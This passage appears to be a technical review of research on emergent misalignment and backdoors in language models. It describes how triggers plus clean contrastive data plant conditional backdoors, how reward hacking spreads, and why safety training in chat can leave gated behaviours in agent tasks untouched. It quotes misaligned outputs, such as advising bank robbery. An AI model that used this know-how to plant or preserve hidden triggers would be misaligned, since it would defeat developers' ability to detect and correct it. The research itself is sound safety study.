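Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. They generated 6,000 questions on each subject, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each kind of answer. They then tested the models on 44 prompts from outside the training data. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme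 and counterfeiting. For every subject, training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and training on correct answers to the same questions did not.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the model, the training data and the judge. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 95% of questions about careers and misaligned answers about 45% of the time on 44 prompts about other subjects, so its behaviour still depended partly on the subject. Training on a random 5% of the data, or about 295 examples, was enough to reach the 45% rate, but 1% was not. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise in misalignment from 0.0% to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B,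 a model ten times larger, after training on risky financial advice.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One of the features that became more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Strengthening an existing persona fits the training set quickly because it makes all the bad answers more likely at once. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment when a grader rewarded wrong answers, even though one score per answer contains far less information than a written example. This suggests that training strengthened a representation of the trait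 that the model already had.

Ordinary training settings do little to keep the trait in its own domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They measured how often each model gave unsafe answers on the subject it was trained on (p_in) and on other subjects, such as cooking and DIY (p_out). For each pair of subjects, the results from different models and settings lay close to one line:

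Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The intercept α and slope β describe how far the trait spreads. With α = −0.5 and β = 0.7, chosen for illustration, a rate of 50% on the trained subject corresponds to 31% on the other subject, and 90% corresponds to 65%.

Changing the size of a LoRA adapter, or the strength of the penalty on large parameters, mostly moved models along the line, so the trait spread less only when the model had also learned it less well. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread more. The slope from medicine to DIY was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. But for excessive flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the rate on other subjects was about the same as on the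 trained one. The line is also only a rough guide to new models, since a fit to four of the models predicted unsafe answers in the fifth with a median R² of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. No schedule produced a model that learned risky financial advice as well as the others did but behaved substantially better elsewhere. They also cite earlier work that found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

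### Examples on the other side

The same examples can have a much narrower effect when they are mixed with other data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 examples containing harmless facts that together pointed to Adolf Hitler. Each example had a trigger, an instruction to put the answer between formatting tags. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: after training on the 90 examples alone, the model adopted Hitler's persona with or without the trigger. When the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples, with answers written by the model itself, the persona appeared only with the trigger.

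Counting the errors that each possible rule would make shows what the ordinary examples add.

| Rule | Errors on 90 examples with the trigger | Errors on 3,000 examples without it |
|---|---|---|
| Always adopt the persona | 0 | 3,000 |
| Adopt it only with the trigger | 0 | 0 |
| Never adopt it | 90 | 0 |

The general rule and the conditional rule fit the 90 examples equally well, so the biases of the training process determine which one the network learns. Only the conditional rule also fits the other 3,000 examples. Examples like these 3,000, which resemble the 90 but lack both the trigger and the behaviour, are called contrastive data.

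Contrastive data can come from the model itself. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins when its system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation, was "You are a helpful assistant." It then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% of its answers under others. In a second run, they added answers that the original model had given with no system prompt. Although the added answers came from only that one context, the average rate across the many other prompts fell to 5.4%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.7%.

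The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to some questions about the sea but to none of the matching general questions. They call this pattern conditional misalignment.

### Three rules for one label

Clarke and colleagues show that the rule a network learns depends on the contrastive data in its training set. They took a small network that already recognised handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and wrongly labelled 7. The network could fit these images by calling every digit a 7, by calling only the digits 0 to 4 a 7, or by calling anything with the patch a 7. The rule it learned depended on which correctly labelled digits the researchers added.

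| Correctly labelled digits in the training data | What the network called a 7 |
|---|---|
| None | Most digits, with or without the patch |
| 2,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 83.5% of digits 0 to 4 without the patch, but only 9.8% of digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with it |
| The same, plus 9,000 images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% of digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, and at most 0.3% of them without it |

Each added set ruled out a broader explanation. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the 9.8% to 6.2%, so the amount of correct data was not the cause. Half of the correctly labelled images also had a patch in the bottom left corner, so the network had to learn which patch mattered.

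For the digits 0 to 4, adding correct images confined a mistake that the network had already been making everywhere. For the other digits, it created a backdoor that had barely existed before. This second effect is unexpected because diluting bad data with good data should weaken the bad data's influence. Clarke and colleagues call the effect homeopathic learning, after the false claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

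### Backdoors that need clean data

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. A copy can acquire a trait from such data even though the trait is not visible in them, which researchers call subliminal learning.

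In this case the copy never answered ordinary questions in German, whoever asked them. The researchers then added clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. With 100,000 clean lists, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. The 5,000 original lists still had no effect when the model trained on them alone for as many steps as on the largest mixture. Even when trained on 100,000 lists written for Michael, with no clean data, the model used German in at most 4.0% of answers. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all or none were Michael's, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A repeat with newly generated data gave 36.7% at that fraction, so the height of the peak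 is uncertain.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without subliminal learning. In the December 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues had trained models to give obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) when asked for a bird species. GPT-4.1 then adopted a broad 19th-century persona, but small open models hardly did. Betley and colleagues call such broad changes from narrow, harmless-looking data "weird generalization".

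Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael in front of 600 such requests. Their clean data were requests from James and Alice with still-current bird names from the same book. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael that showed the persona from 8.1% to 71.9%. These figures are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. In related runs with another model, a person checked 220 answers that the judge had marked as showing the persona and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

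Their third language experiment concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting how a task is graded. One training task was to define "genetic algorithm", with a better score for a higher proportion of technical terms, and the answer was little more than a list of such terms. They added an inoculation prompt to the examples. This is an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, used only during training so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction. Here, the instruction was that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script.

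After training on 970 reward-hacking examples, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When 776 of the examples were replaced with honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one. Both training sets were the same size, so the number of steps was the same. The increase is modest, and the figures are slightly high because Clarke and colleagues chose the point in each run when the rate was highest. But the worst answers were serious, including advice to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery.

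### What the effect depends on

The trigger is essential. Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples in nine versions of the German experiment, and the rate fell to zero every time, in some cases from above 90%. Without the name, a request from Michael looks the same as a clean request, so the model cannot learn to treat them differently.

Clean data also have to resemble the poisoned examples (those with the trigger). In the German experiment, general instructions and answers had no effect when they replaced all the clean lists. When they replaced only half, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. With the bird names, modern names for the same birds worked best as clean data. They produced the persona in 60.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael, compared with about 40% for other current bird names and almost none for general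 instructions. Resemblance mattered less in the reward-hacking experiment, where the rate was 15.7% with closely matched answers, 9.7% with general instructions, 6.0% with mathematics problems and 6.7% with no clean data.

The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Adding 400 lists from Michael to 100,000 clean ones had no effect. Adding 500 produced German in 18% of answers by the end of training, and adding 5,000 produced it in 72%. The threshold was close to an average of one poisoned example per batch, the group of examples used for one training step.

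The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the parameters, made a large difference. With AdamW, a common choice that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, another small model called Gemma answered in German at rates between 88% and 98%. With plain gradient descent, which doesn't make this adjustment, it never answered in German. In the bird experiment, plain gradient descent produced a weak persona, but it appeared about as often on control prompts (10.1% of answers) as in answers to Michael (8.8%). Plain gradient descent may have trained the models too little. The size of the LoRA adapter mattered much less, and even the smallest possible adapter could learn the backdoor.

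### Dividing the credit between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a simple statistical model. Each poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, and it shows an amount θ of the trait. Let t be the amount that the network attributes to the task and g the amount that it attributes to the trigger. Training then minimises

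n_p(θ − t − g)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c g²

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, and the second is the error on the clean ones. The clean examples lack the trait, so anything attributed to the task is a mistake there. q ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one.

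The last two terms are penalties that keep the network close to the original model, as in ridge regression. They act like imaginary examples without the trait, of which *a* contain only the task and *c* contain only the trigger. The task affects the whole prompt and the trigger is a single name, so a network can produce the trait from the task with a much smaller change than from the trigger. This makes *a* much smaller than *c*.

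Setting the slope of the total to zero in both t and g gives

n_p(θ − t − g) = (a + q n_c) t = c g

So the trait divides into three parts. The trigger receives a share proportional to 1/c, the task a share proportional to 1/(a + q n_c), and a share proportional to 1/n_p remains unlearned. Writing L for the trigger's share of θ,

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so L is also the fraction of the trait that should appear in the response. The shares below use a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1.

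| Clean examples (n_c) | Trigger (L) | Task | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the model associates almost all of the trait with the task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples penalize that association, and the model associates the trait with the trigger instead. Unrelated data (q = 0) leave L at 0.03. L can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data there is, which limits it to 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500. Clarke and colleagues chose a and c for illustration, so the formula explains the shape of the results but not the exact percentages.

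Measurements inside the network fit this account. Telling Qwen3-8B to answer in German shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, by 736 units on the scale Clarke and colleagues used. In a copy trained only on 100,000 of Michael's lists, activity moved about 100 units in that direction for prompts with his name and 51 for prompts with other names. The copy didn't answer in German in either case. In a copy trained on 5,000 of these lists and 100,000 clean ones, activity moved 600 units in that direction for Michael's name. For other names, it shifted almost at right angles to the German direction.

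Clarke and colleagues compare the effect to blocking, a well-known phenomenon in animal conditioning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, an animal learns from the difference between what happens and what all the cues present had together predicted. If a tone already predicts food, an animal that then gets the tone and a light before food learns little about the light, because the food is no surprise. If the tone later sounds without food, its association weakens, and the light can gain strength when the two next appear together before food. The clean examples are like the tone without food. Gradient starvation is a similar effect in neural networks, where learning one predictive feature leaves too little error for the network to learn another. The race between pathways that Saxe and colleagues analysed was also similar.

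The statistical model leaves several results unexplained. According to the formula, L stays near zero without clean data, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. But Gemma learned the German backdoor from Michael's lists alone when it had at least 50,000, and with 200,000 it always answered Michael in German and never answered anyone else in German. The formula also doesn't account for batches or the optimiser, although both affected the results.

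It doesn't describe emergent misalignment either, because there the trait appears in conversations that contain neither the task nor a trigger. It could be extended with a third feature present in every prompt, such as the Assistant's general character. Ordinary conversation would then count as contrastive data, even if it were unrelated to the bad examples. Some results fit this idea. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on narrow bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat data, and only one was substantially misaligned, at 18%. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and between 19% and 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they put an inoculation prompt on those examples and added 30,000 general instructions without it, the rate was about 50% with the prompt and at most 5.4% without it.

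### When one side is enough

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) found that models can tie misalignment to a trigger even when the training data contain no ordinary examples without it. Three models were trained only on harmful advice, with every request ending in an instruction to answer between start and end tags. After training on medical advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of unrelated prompts that included the instruction and to at most 1.0% of those that did not. Containment was weaker for financial advice, where up to 16.25% of answers were misaligned without the trigger. In the Hitler experiment, which used a similar pair of tags, the persona spread to prompts without the tags when the ordinary examples were missing. The two studies used different models and taught different traits, and neither study explains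 why their results conflict.

The prominence of the trigger may be part of the answer. In the formula, a more prominent trigger has a smaller c. If the trigger is as prominent as the task (c = a = 50), the trigger receives about half of the trait without any clean data. Zhao and colleagues have evidence consistent with this. They trained 120 models, each under one of 15 system prompts, and measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before training. The further a prompt moved it, the more closely the learned behaviour stayed tied to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two model families.

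Even a prominent trigger doesn't reliably contain a behaviour by itself. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", with no clean data. Without the prompt, 11.3% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 54.0% for a model trained without the prompt. When they varied the prompt's wording during training, the rate without the prompt rose to 24.2%. At a higher learning rate, the prompt no longer contained the behaviour at all.

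A large network easily learns to behave differently in two cases when its training data contain examples of both and a cue that distinguishes them. If the data contain examples of only one case, the behaviour may stay tied to the cue, spread to every context or fail to appear in ordinary conversation, depending on the cue, the model and the training settings. The cue can be accidental, as some are in commercial training data.

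## Why training in one context can leave behaviour in another unchanged

A developer who finds a bad behaviour in ordinary chat will usually train the model to stop it there. The model may also do agent tasks, in which it works through many steps with tools such as a web browser, and the developer would like the correction to apply to those too. How far the correction carries over depends on how much the model uses the same parameters in the same way in both contexts.

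### The effect of one training step on another input

Let f(x) be a score that the model computes for an input x, such as the score for a harmful answer. Let e(x) be its error, meaning the score minus the value it should have. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the score would change if each parameter rose slightly. Training on x moves each parameter in proportion to its entry in that list:

Δθ = −η × e(x) × ∇f(x)

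Here Δθ is the change in the parameters and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the step reduce the error. To find the effect on another input x′, multiply each parameter's change by its effect on the score at x′ and add up the results:

Δf(x′) ≈ −η × K(x′, x) × e(x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

K is the gradient overlap, also called the neural tangent kernel. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. K is large when the two scores depend on the same parameters in the same direction. It is zero when they depend on different parameters, or when the products cancel. When K is negative, correcting the behaviour at x makes it worse at x′.

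### Two contexts with one shared feature

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of three features. One appears in both chat and agent tasks with strength s, one appears only in chat, and one appears only in agent tasks. A chat input is (s, 1, 0) and an agent input is (s, 0, 1). The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of features, so K(chat, chat) = s² + 1 and K(agent, chat) = s². Each training step on chat therefore moves the agent score s²/(s² + 1) times as far as it moves the chat score. This ratio is the same at every step, so it also applies to the whole correction.

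Suppose the score is the log-odds of a harmful answer over a safe one. It starts at 4 in both contexts, which makes the harmful answer 98.2% likely. Training on chat alone then lowers the chat score to −4.

| Strength of the shared feature (s) | Share of the correction that reaches agent tasks | Harmful answers in chat | Harmful answers in agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
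| 1 | 50% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

The same formula predicts that the correction will not transfer in one case and will mostly transfer in another. Chat tests give the same result in all three rows, so we can't use them to determine which case applies.

Training in more contexts helps the correction reach new ones if they all contain the shared feature. With n training contexts, each with one feature of its own, the share of the correction that reaches a new context is ns²/(ns² + 1). For s = 0.2, this is 4% with one context, 29% with ten and 80% with a hundred. The shared weight has an advantage because every training context updates it, as with the shared pathway in the neural race that Saxe and colleagues described.

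### Measured influence between examples

A language model gives a score to every possible token, and the formula needs two more pieces to turn changes in scores into changes in probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect of one step as

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

where π is the model's policy. G is the error for each token, equal to the probability the model gave it minus the probability it should have given. If the correct token has a probability of 60%, its entry is −0.4, and at 99% it is only −0.01. An example that the model has nearly learned therefore has little effect anywhere. K is now a table of overlaps between the scores of different tokens. A subtracts the average change in score, because raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities as they were.

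For example, when a network trains on a picture of a handwritten 4, the probability of the label 4 rises for other pictures of a 4. It also rises for pictures of a 9, which look similar, even though that label is wrong for them. It hardly changes for pictures that look very different.

Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets. Every 25 training steps, they measured the probability of various responses to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the response in the training data rose throughout. The probability of rephrased versions, which the models never trained on, rose slightly at first and then fell. This fits the formula. The overlap raises the probability of similar responses, but probabilities must add up to one, so the growing probability of the trained response eventually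 lowers the others. The probability of scrambled versions, which have little overlap with normal English, fell from the start.

The probability of correct answers to other training questions kept rising, even when they were paired with the wrong question, which may be one reason fine-tuning can make some kinds of hallucination more common. Rephrasings that kept the trained response's format but changed its meaning also usually remained more probable than those that kept its meaning but changed its format. Ren and Sutherland suggest this means the effects of fine-tuning may depend more on format than on meaning. If so, training on chat messages could have little effect on behaviour in a context made up of tool calls, even when both involve the same ethical question.

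Too much overlap can also cause problems. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. It measures how training on one prompt influences the answers to others. To keep the calculation manageable, it uses only the first token of each answer.

### Two ways the signal vanishes

The change at x′ is a product, so it is zero if either the gradient overlap or the error is zero. Either factor can be zero for a conditional behaviour when its trigger is missing from the training data.

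A closed gate removes the overlap. The hand-built gate ReLU(10c − 5) has three parameters: the 10, the −5 and the weight of 2 that connects it to the refusal token. Without the trigger, the ReLU's input is −5 and its output is 0. A slight change to any of the three parameters doesn't affect the answer, so their gradients are all zero. Training on inputs without the trigger therefore leaves the gate unchanged, however long it continues.

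Gates in real models rarely close completely. Many models use smooth alternatives to ReLU, so a closed gate still passes a tiny signal. The slope of GELU, a common choice, is about −0.000007 at an input of −5. Developers also often use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step whether or not it affects the answer. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink the gate's weights by only 0.1%.

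Training can also change the gated behaviour through other parameters. If it lowered the refusal score on all inputs by more than 6 points, the model would usually help even with the trigger present. But without the trigger the model refuses only 1.8% of the time, so the error that could drive such a change starts small and shrinks with every step.

A behaviour that never occurs in training produces no error to correct. In reinforcement learning, the average push on an answer's score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose a good answer earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and the bad one has probability p. The downward push on the bad answer is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and about one millionth when p is one in a million. At one in a million, the bad answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing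 in 100,000 samples.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same dependence with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes under selection. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the rate of change depends on p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between answers with and without it, where p is the fraction of answers that have the trait. The paper first tests the equation on a small policy with a fixed list of possible answers. Every run used the same reward, but the trait's starting frequency and its correlation with answer quality varied. Traits associated with high reward became more common and those associated with low reward became rarer, even though the reward function did not include them.

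When a model doesn't make the error that training is meant to correct, developers can write the bad answers themselves. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland found that this has a side effect when the rejected answer is already unlikely, which they call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and one large training step, with a learning rate of 1, pushes down the third. The probabilities become 88.4%, 11.4% and 0.2%. The most likely answer gains, while the second loses about 40% of its probability although nothing in the training data counted against it.

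The same effect appeared in language models. During DPO, almost every tracked response became less likely, including the preferred ones. The exception was the response made by taking the model's most probable token at each step, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. The remedy tested was to train on both preferred and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were less unlikely when it began. But bad answers written for chat still don't contain the trigger, so a gate that opens only on the trigger stays closed during DPO too.

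### How far the approximation holds

The formula describes one small step, but a large fine-tuning run takes thousands, and the overlap can change during the run. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the full theory's assumptions: infinitely wide layers, infinitely small steps, unlimited training time, and parameters that stay close to their starting values. No real fine-tuning run meets the first three assumptions.

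The last assumption has some support. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) notes that the approximation often fails for networks of finite width, but argues that it mostly holds in fine-tuning because the parameters of many pretrained models move relatively little. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its approximation. Ren and Sutherland are more cautious, saying that a constant overlap may be too strong an assumption for language models. They treat the overlap as a measure of similarity that changes slowly.

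The example with chat and agent tasks shows what can go wrong. Suppose training can change the strength of the shared feature, s, as well as the weights. It starts from s = 0.2 with every weight at zero and takes very small steps to raise the chat score.

| Required rise in the chat score | Transfer predicted from the starting overlap | Actual transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% |
| 5 | 4% | 46% |
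| 10 | 4% | 67% |

If training can strengthen the shared feature but not the feature that belongs only to chat, each step strengthens the shared feature and the weight attached to it, which increases the overlap for the next step. The starting overlap therefore predicts the transfer from a large correction very poorly. If training can also strengthen the chat-only feature, that feature grows at the same relative rate, and the transfer stays at 4% for a correction of any size.

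The objection is therefore right about forecasts for long training runs, but the formula for a single small step remains accurate if researchers remeasure the overlap as training proceeds. The argument about the closed gate also holds, as long as training doesn't change the earlier layers so much that the gate opens on ordinary inputs.

### Forgetting and model size

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task damages what a network learned from earlier ones. A model that forgets little should therefore also keep its unwanted behaviours in contexts that later training doesn't cover. Several early studies found that larger networks forget less. The cancellation that kept tasks apart in the networks with random keys works better in wider networks, which might be one reason. Real gradients aren't random, but *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that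 width had a surprisingly large effect on forgetting.

In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) took networks pretrained on about 14 million images and fine-tuned each to recognise five kinds of object, then five others. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Networks without pretraining forgot much more, and making them larger gave no clear improvement.

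Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how much the networks' internal activity overlapped for different kinds of object. In one network, the average overlap was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it, where 0 means no overlap. Among pretrained networks, larger ones had less overlap. Measuring this overlap is close to measuring gradient overlap, because the gradient for the weights in a network's last layer is the activity that feeds into them.

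Even the largest networks forgot some things. Fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers cut the 86.7-million-parameter network's accuracy on its pretraining task from 47.7% to 30.2%. The accuracy of the smallest network of the same design fell from 27.2% to 0.9%. In a preliminary test, language models with up to 8.6 billion parameters trained on film reviews and then on Wikipedia, and larger models again did better on the two tasks together.

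Later results are mixed. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites a study in which forgetting worsened as language models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer training removed the advantage of size. Its own experiments suggest that the effect of size depends on how much the network's internal features change. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) summarises studies of language models in which pretraining reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

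*A Deafening Silence* (2026) offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. In the Pythia family of language models, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats per token in a model with 160 million parameters to 0.10 in one with 12 billion. A loss of 3.1 nats typically cuts the correct token's probability to about a twentieth of its former value, while a loss of 0.10 leaves about 90% of it. But the larger models also received far fewer fine-tuning tokens per parameter. A model with 410 million parameters forgot 1.27 nats after training on 400 million tokens of code, ten times as many as before. The paper concludes that forgetting in large models is "deferred rather than absent". If so, a behaviour that survives a short fine-tuning run in a large model might not survive a much longer one.

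### Why on-policy training forgets less

The method of training matters as well as its length. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned copies of a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings for each. As the models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models reached similar performance on the new task only by losing ability on those benchmarks. This trade-off was the same in supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

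Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the model's answers on the new task alone. They compared the answers before and after training using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with digits and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the parameters explained only between 34% and 58% in the small experiment.

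Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model's divergence from the original small because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training only rewards correct solutions, whichever method they use, the model ends up using A 75% of the time and B 25%, the same 3 to 1 ratio as before. Its divergence from the original model is 0.92 nats. If the model instead learns from a textbook that always uses B, it ends up always using B, with a divergence of 2.30 nats. Both trained models always solve the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions which neural networks don't fully meet, reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy closest to the original.

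Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning by training on responses the model itself writes, called on-policy data, and by penalising wrong answers. Researchers tested which difference reduced forgetting. Models trained only on their own correct answers forgot as little as those trained with full reinforcement learning. Models trained on both good and bad answers from other sources forgot about as much as those trained with supervised fine-tuning. The advantage therefore came from on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning did even better than reinforcement learning when the researchers calculated the closest correct labels for the digits and used those as training data.

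They say they don't know why a large divergence on the new task disrupts old ones, but gradient overlap is probably part of the answer. In the digit experiment, they compared individual training steps with the direction in parameter space that would most damage the old task. Steps that produced a larger divergence also tended to point more in that direction.

This conservatism is a drawback for safety training, because a method that preserves a model's knowledge of history while teaching it to answer chat messages politely may also preserve a bad habit in agent tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues measured only useful abilities, but their explanation does not distinguish these from bad habits.

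### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that behaviour from pretraining is hard to remove because there is so much pretraining data. They treat a model as a compression program, since training it to predict data better also trains it to encode that data more compactly. A model with limited capacity that must compress several datasets together gains most by fitting the largest one well.

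From this, and from an assumption about how often different responses occur in each dataset, they derive what happens when further training disturbs the model. The change in how well the model fits each dataset is inversely proportional to the size of that dataset:

n₁ × Δ₁ ≈ n₂ × Δ₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the pretraining and safety datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses of fit. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger, a disturbance that costs 0.001 bits per token on them costs about 1 bit on the safety data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They call the effect elasticity.

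The first of two experiments tested for a pull back towards the original model after fine-tuning. It saved three versions of a model at successive points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. This is only moderate evidence of such a pull, because the gaps were often small, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss also depends on how predictable each version's answers are.

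In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues tested for a rebound by training models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster, and ended up less safe than the others. After the sharp initial fall, the decline slowed. The results were similar when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and then levelled off more. More pretraining had the same effect in another small model. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Ji and colleagues leave measuring how elasticity changes with size to future work.

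Larger models forget less in some experiments but lose their safety training faster in these. Gradient overlap explains the difference. The unsafe answers here were responses to the same kind of prompt as the safe ones, so the overlap was high and the training directly reversed what the model had learned. Ramasesh and colleagues trained their networks on different objects, where the overlap was lower.

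Elasticity also doesn't make a backdoor especially durable. A backdoor planted with a few hundred examples comes from a small dataset too, so by the compression argument it should be at least as fragile as safety training. It can still last if later training never triggers it. The compression argument better explains why behaviours common in pretraining text, such as insults or confident nonsense, persist.

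### A thin wrapper over intact abilities

Elasticity suggests that fine-tuning changes a model less than its new behaviour implies. Jain, Kirk and Lubana had already found this by examining models internally in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They reported that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities. It usually added a minimal transformation, which they call a wrapper, that made the abilities appear to have changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task where a hidden ability was useful, the ability returned within a few training steps.

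A small calculation shows why training might produce a wrapper. Suppose an ability contributes v × h to an answer's score, where h is the result of a long calculation with many parameters and v is a single weight that passes h on. If h = 10, v = 1, and the squared gradients of h with respect to all the earlier parameters add up to 10, then the score's squared gradient is 100 for v and 10 for the earlier parameters combined. In the first small step, v therefore accounts for 100/110, or 91%, of the change in the score.

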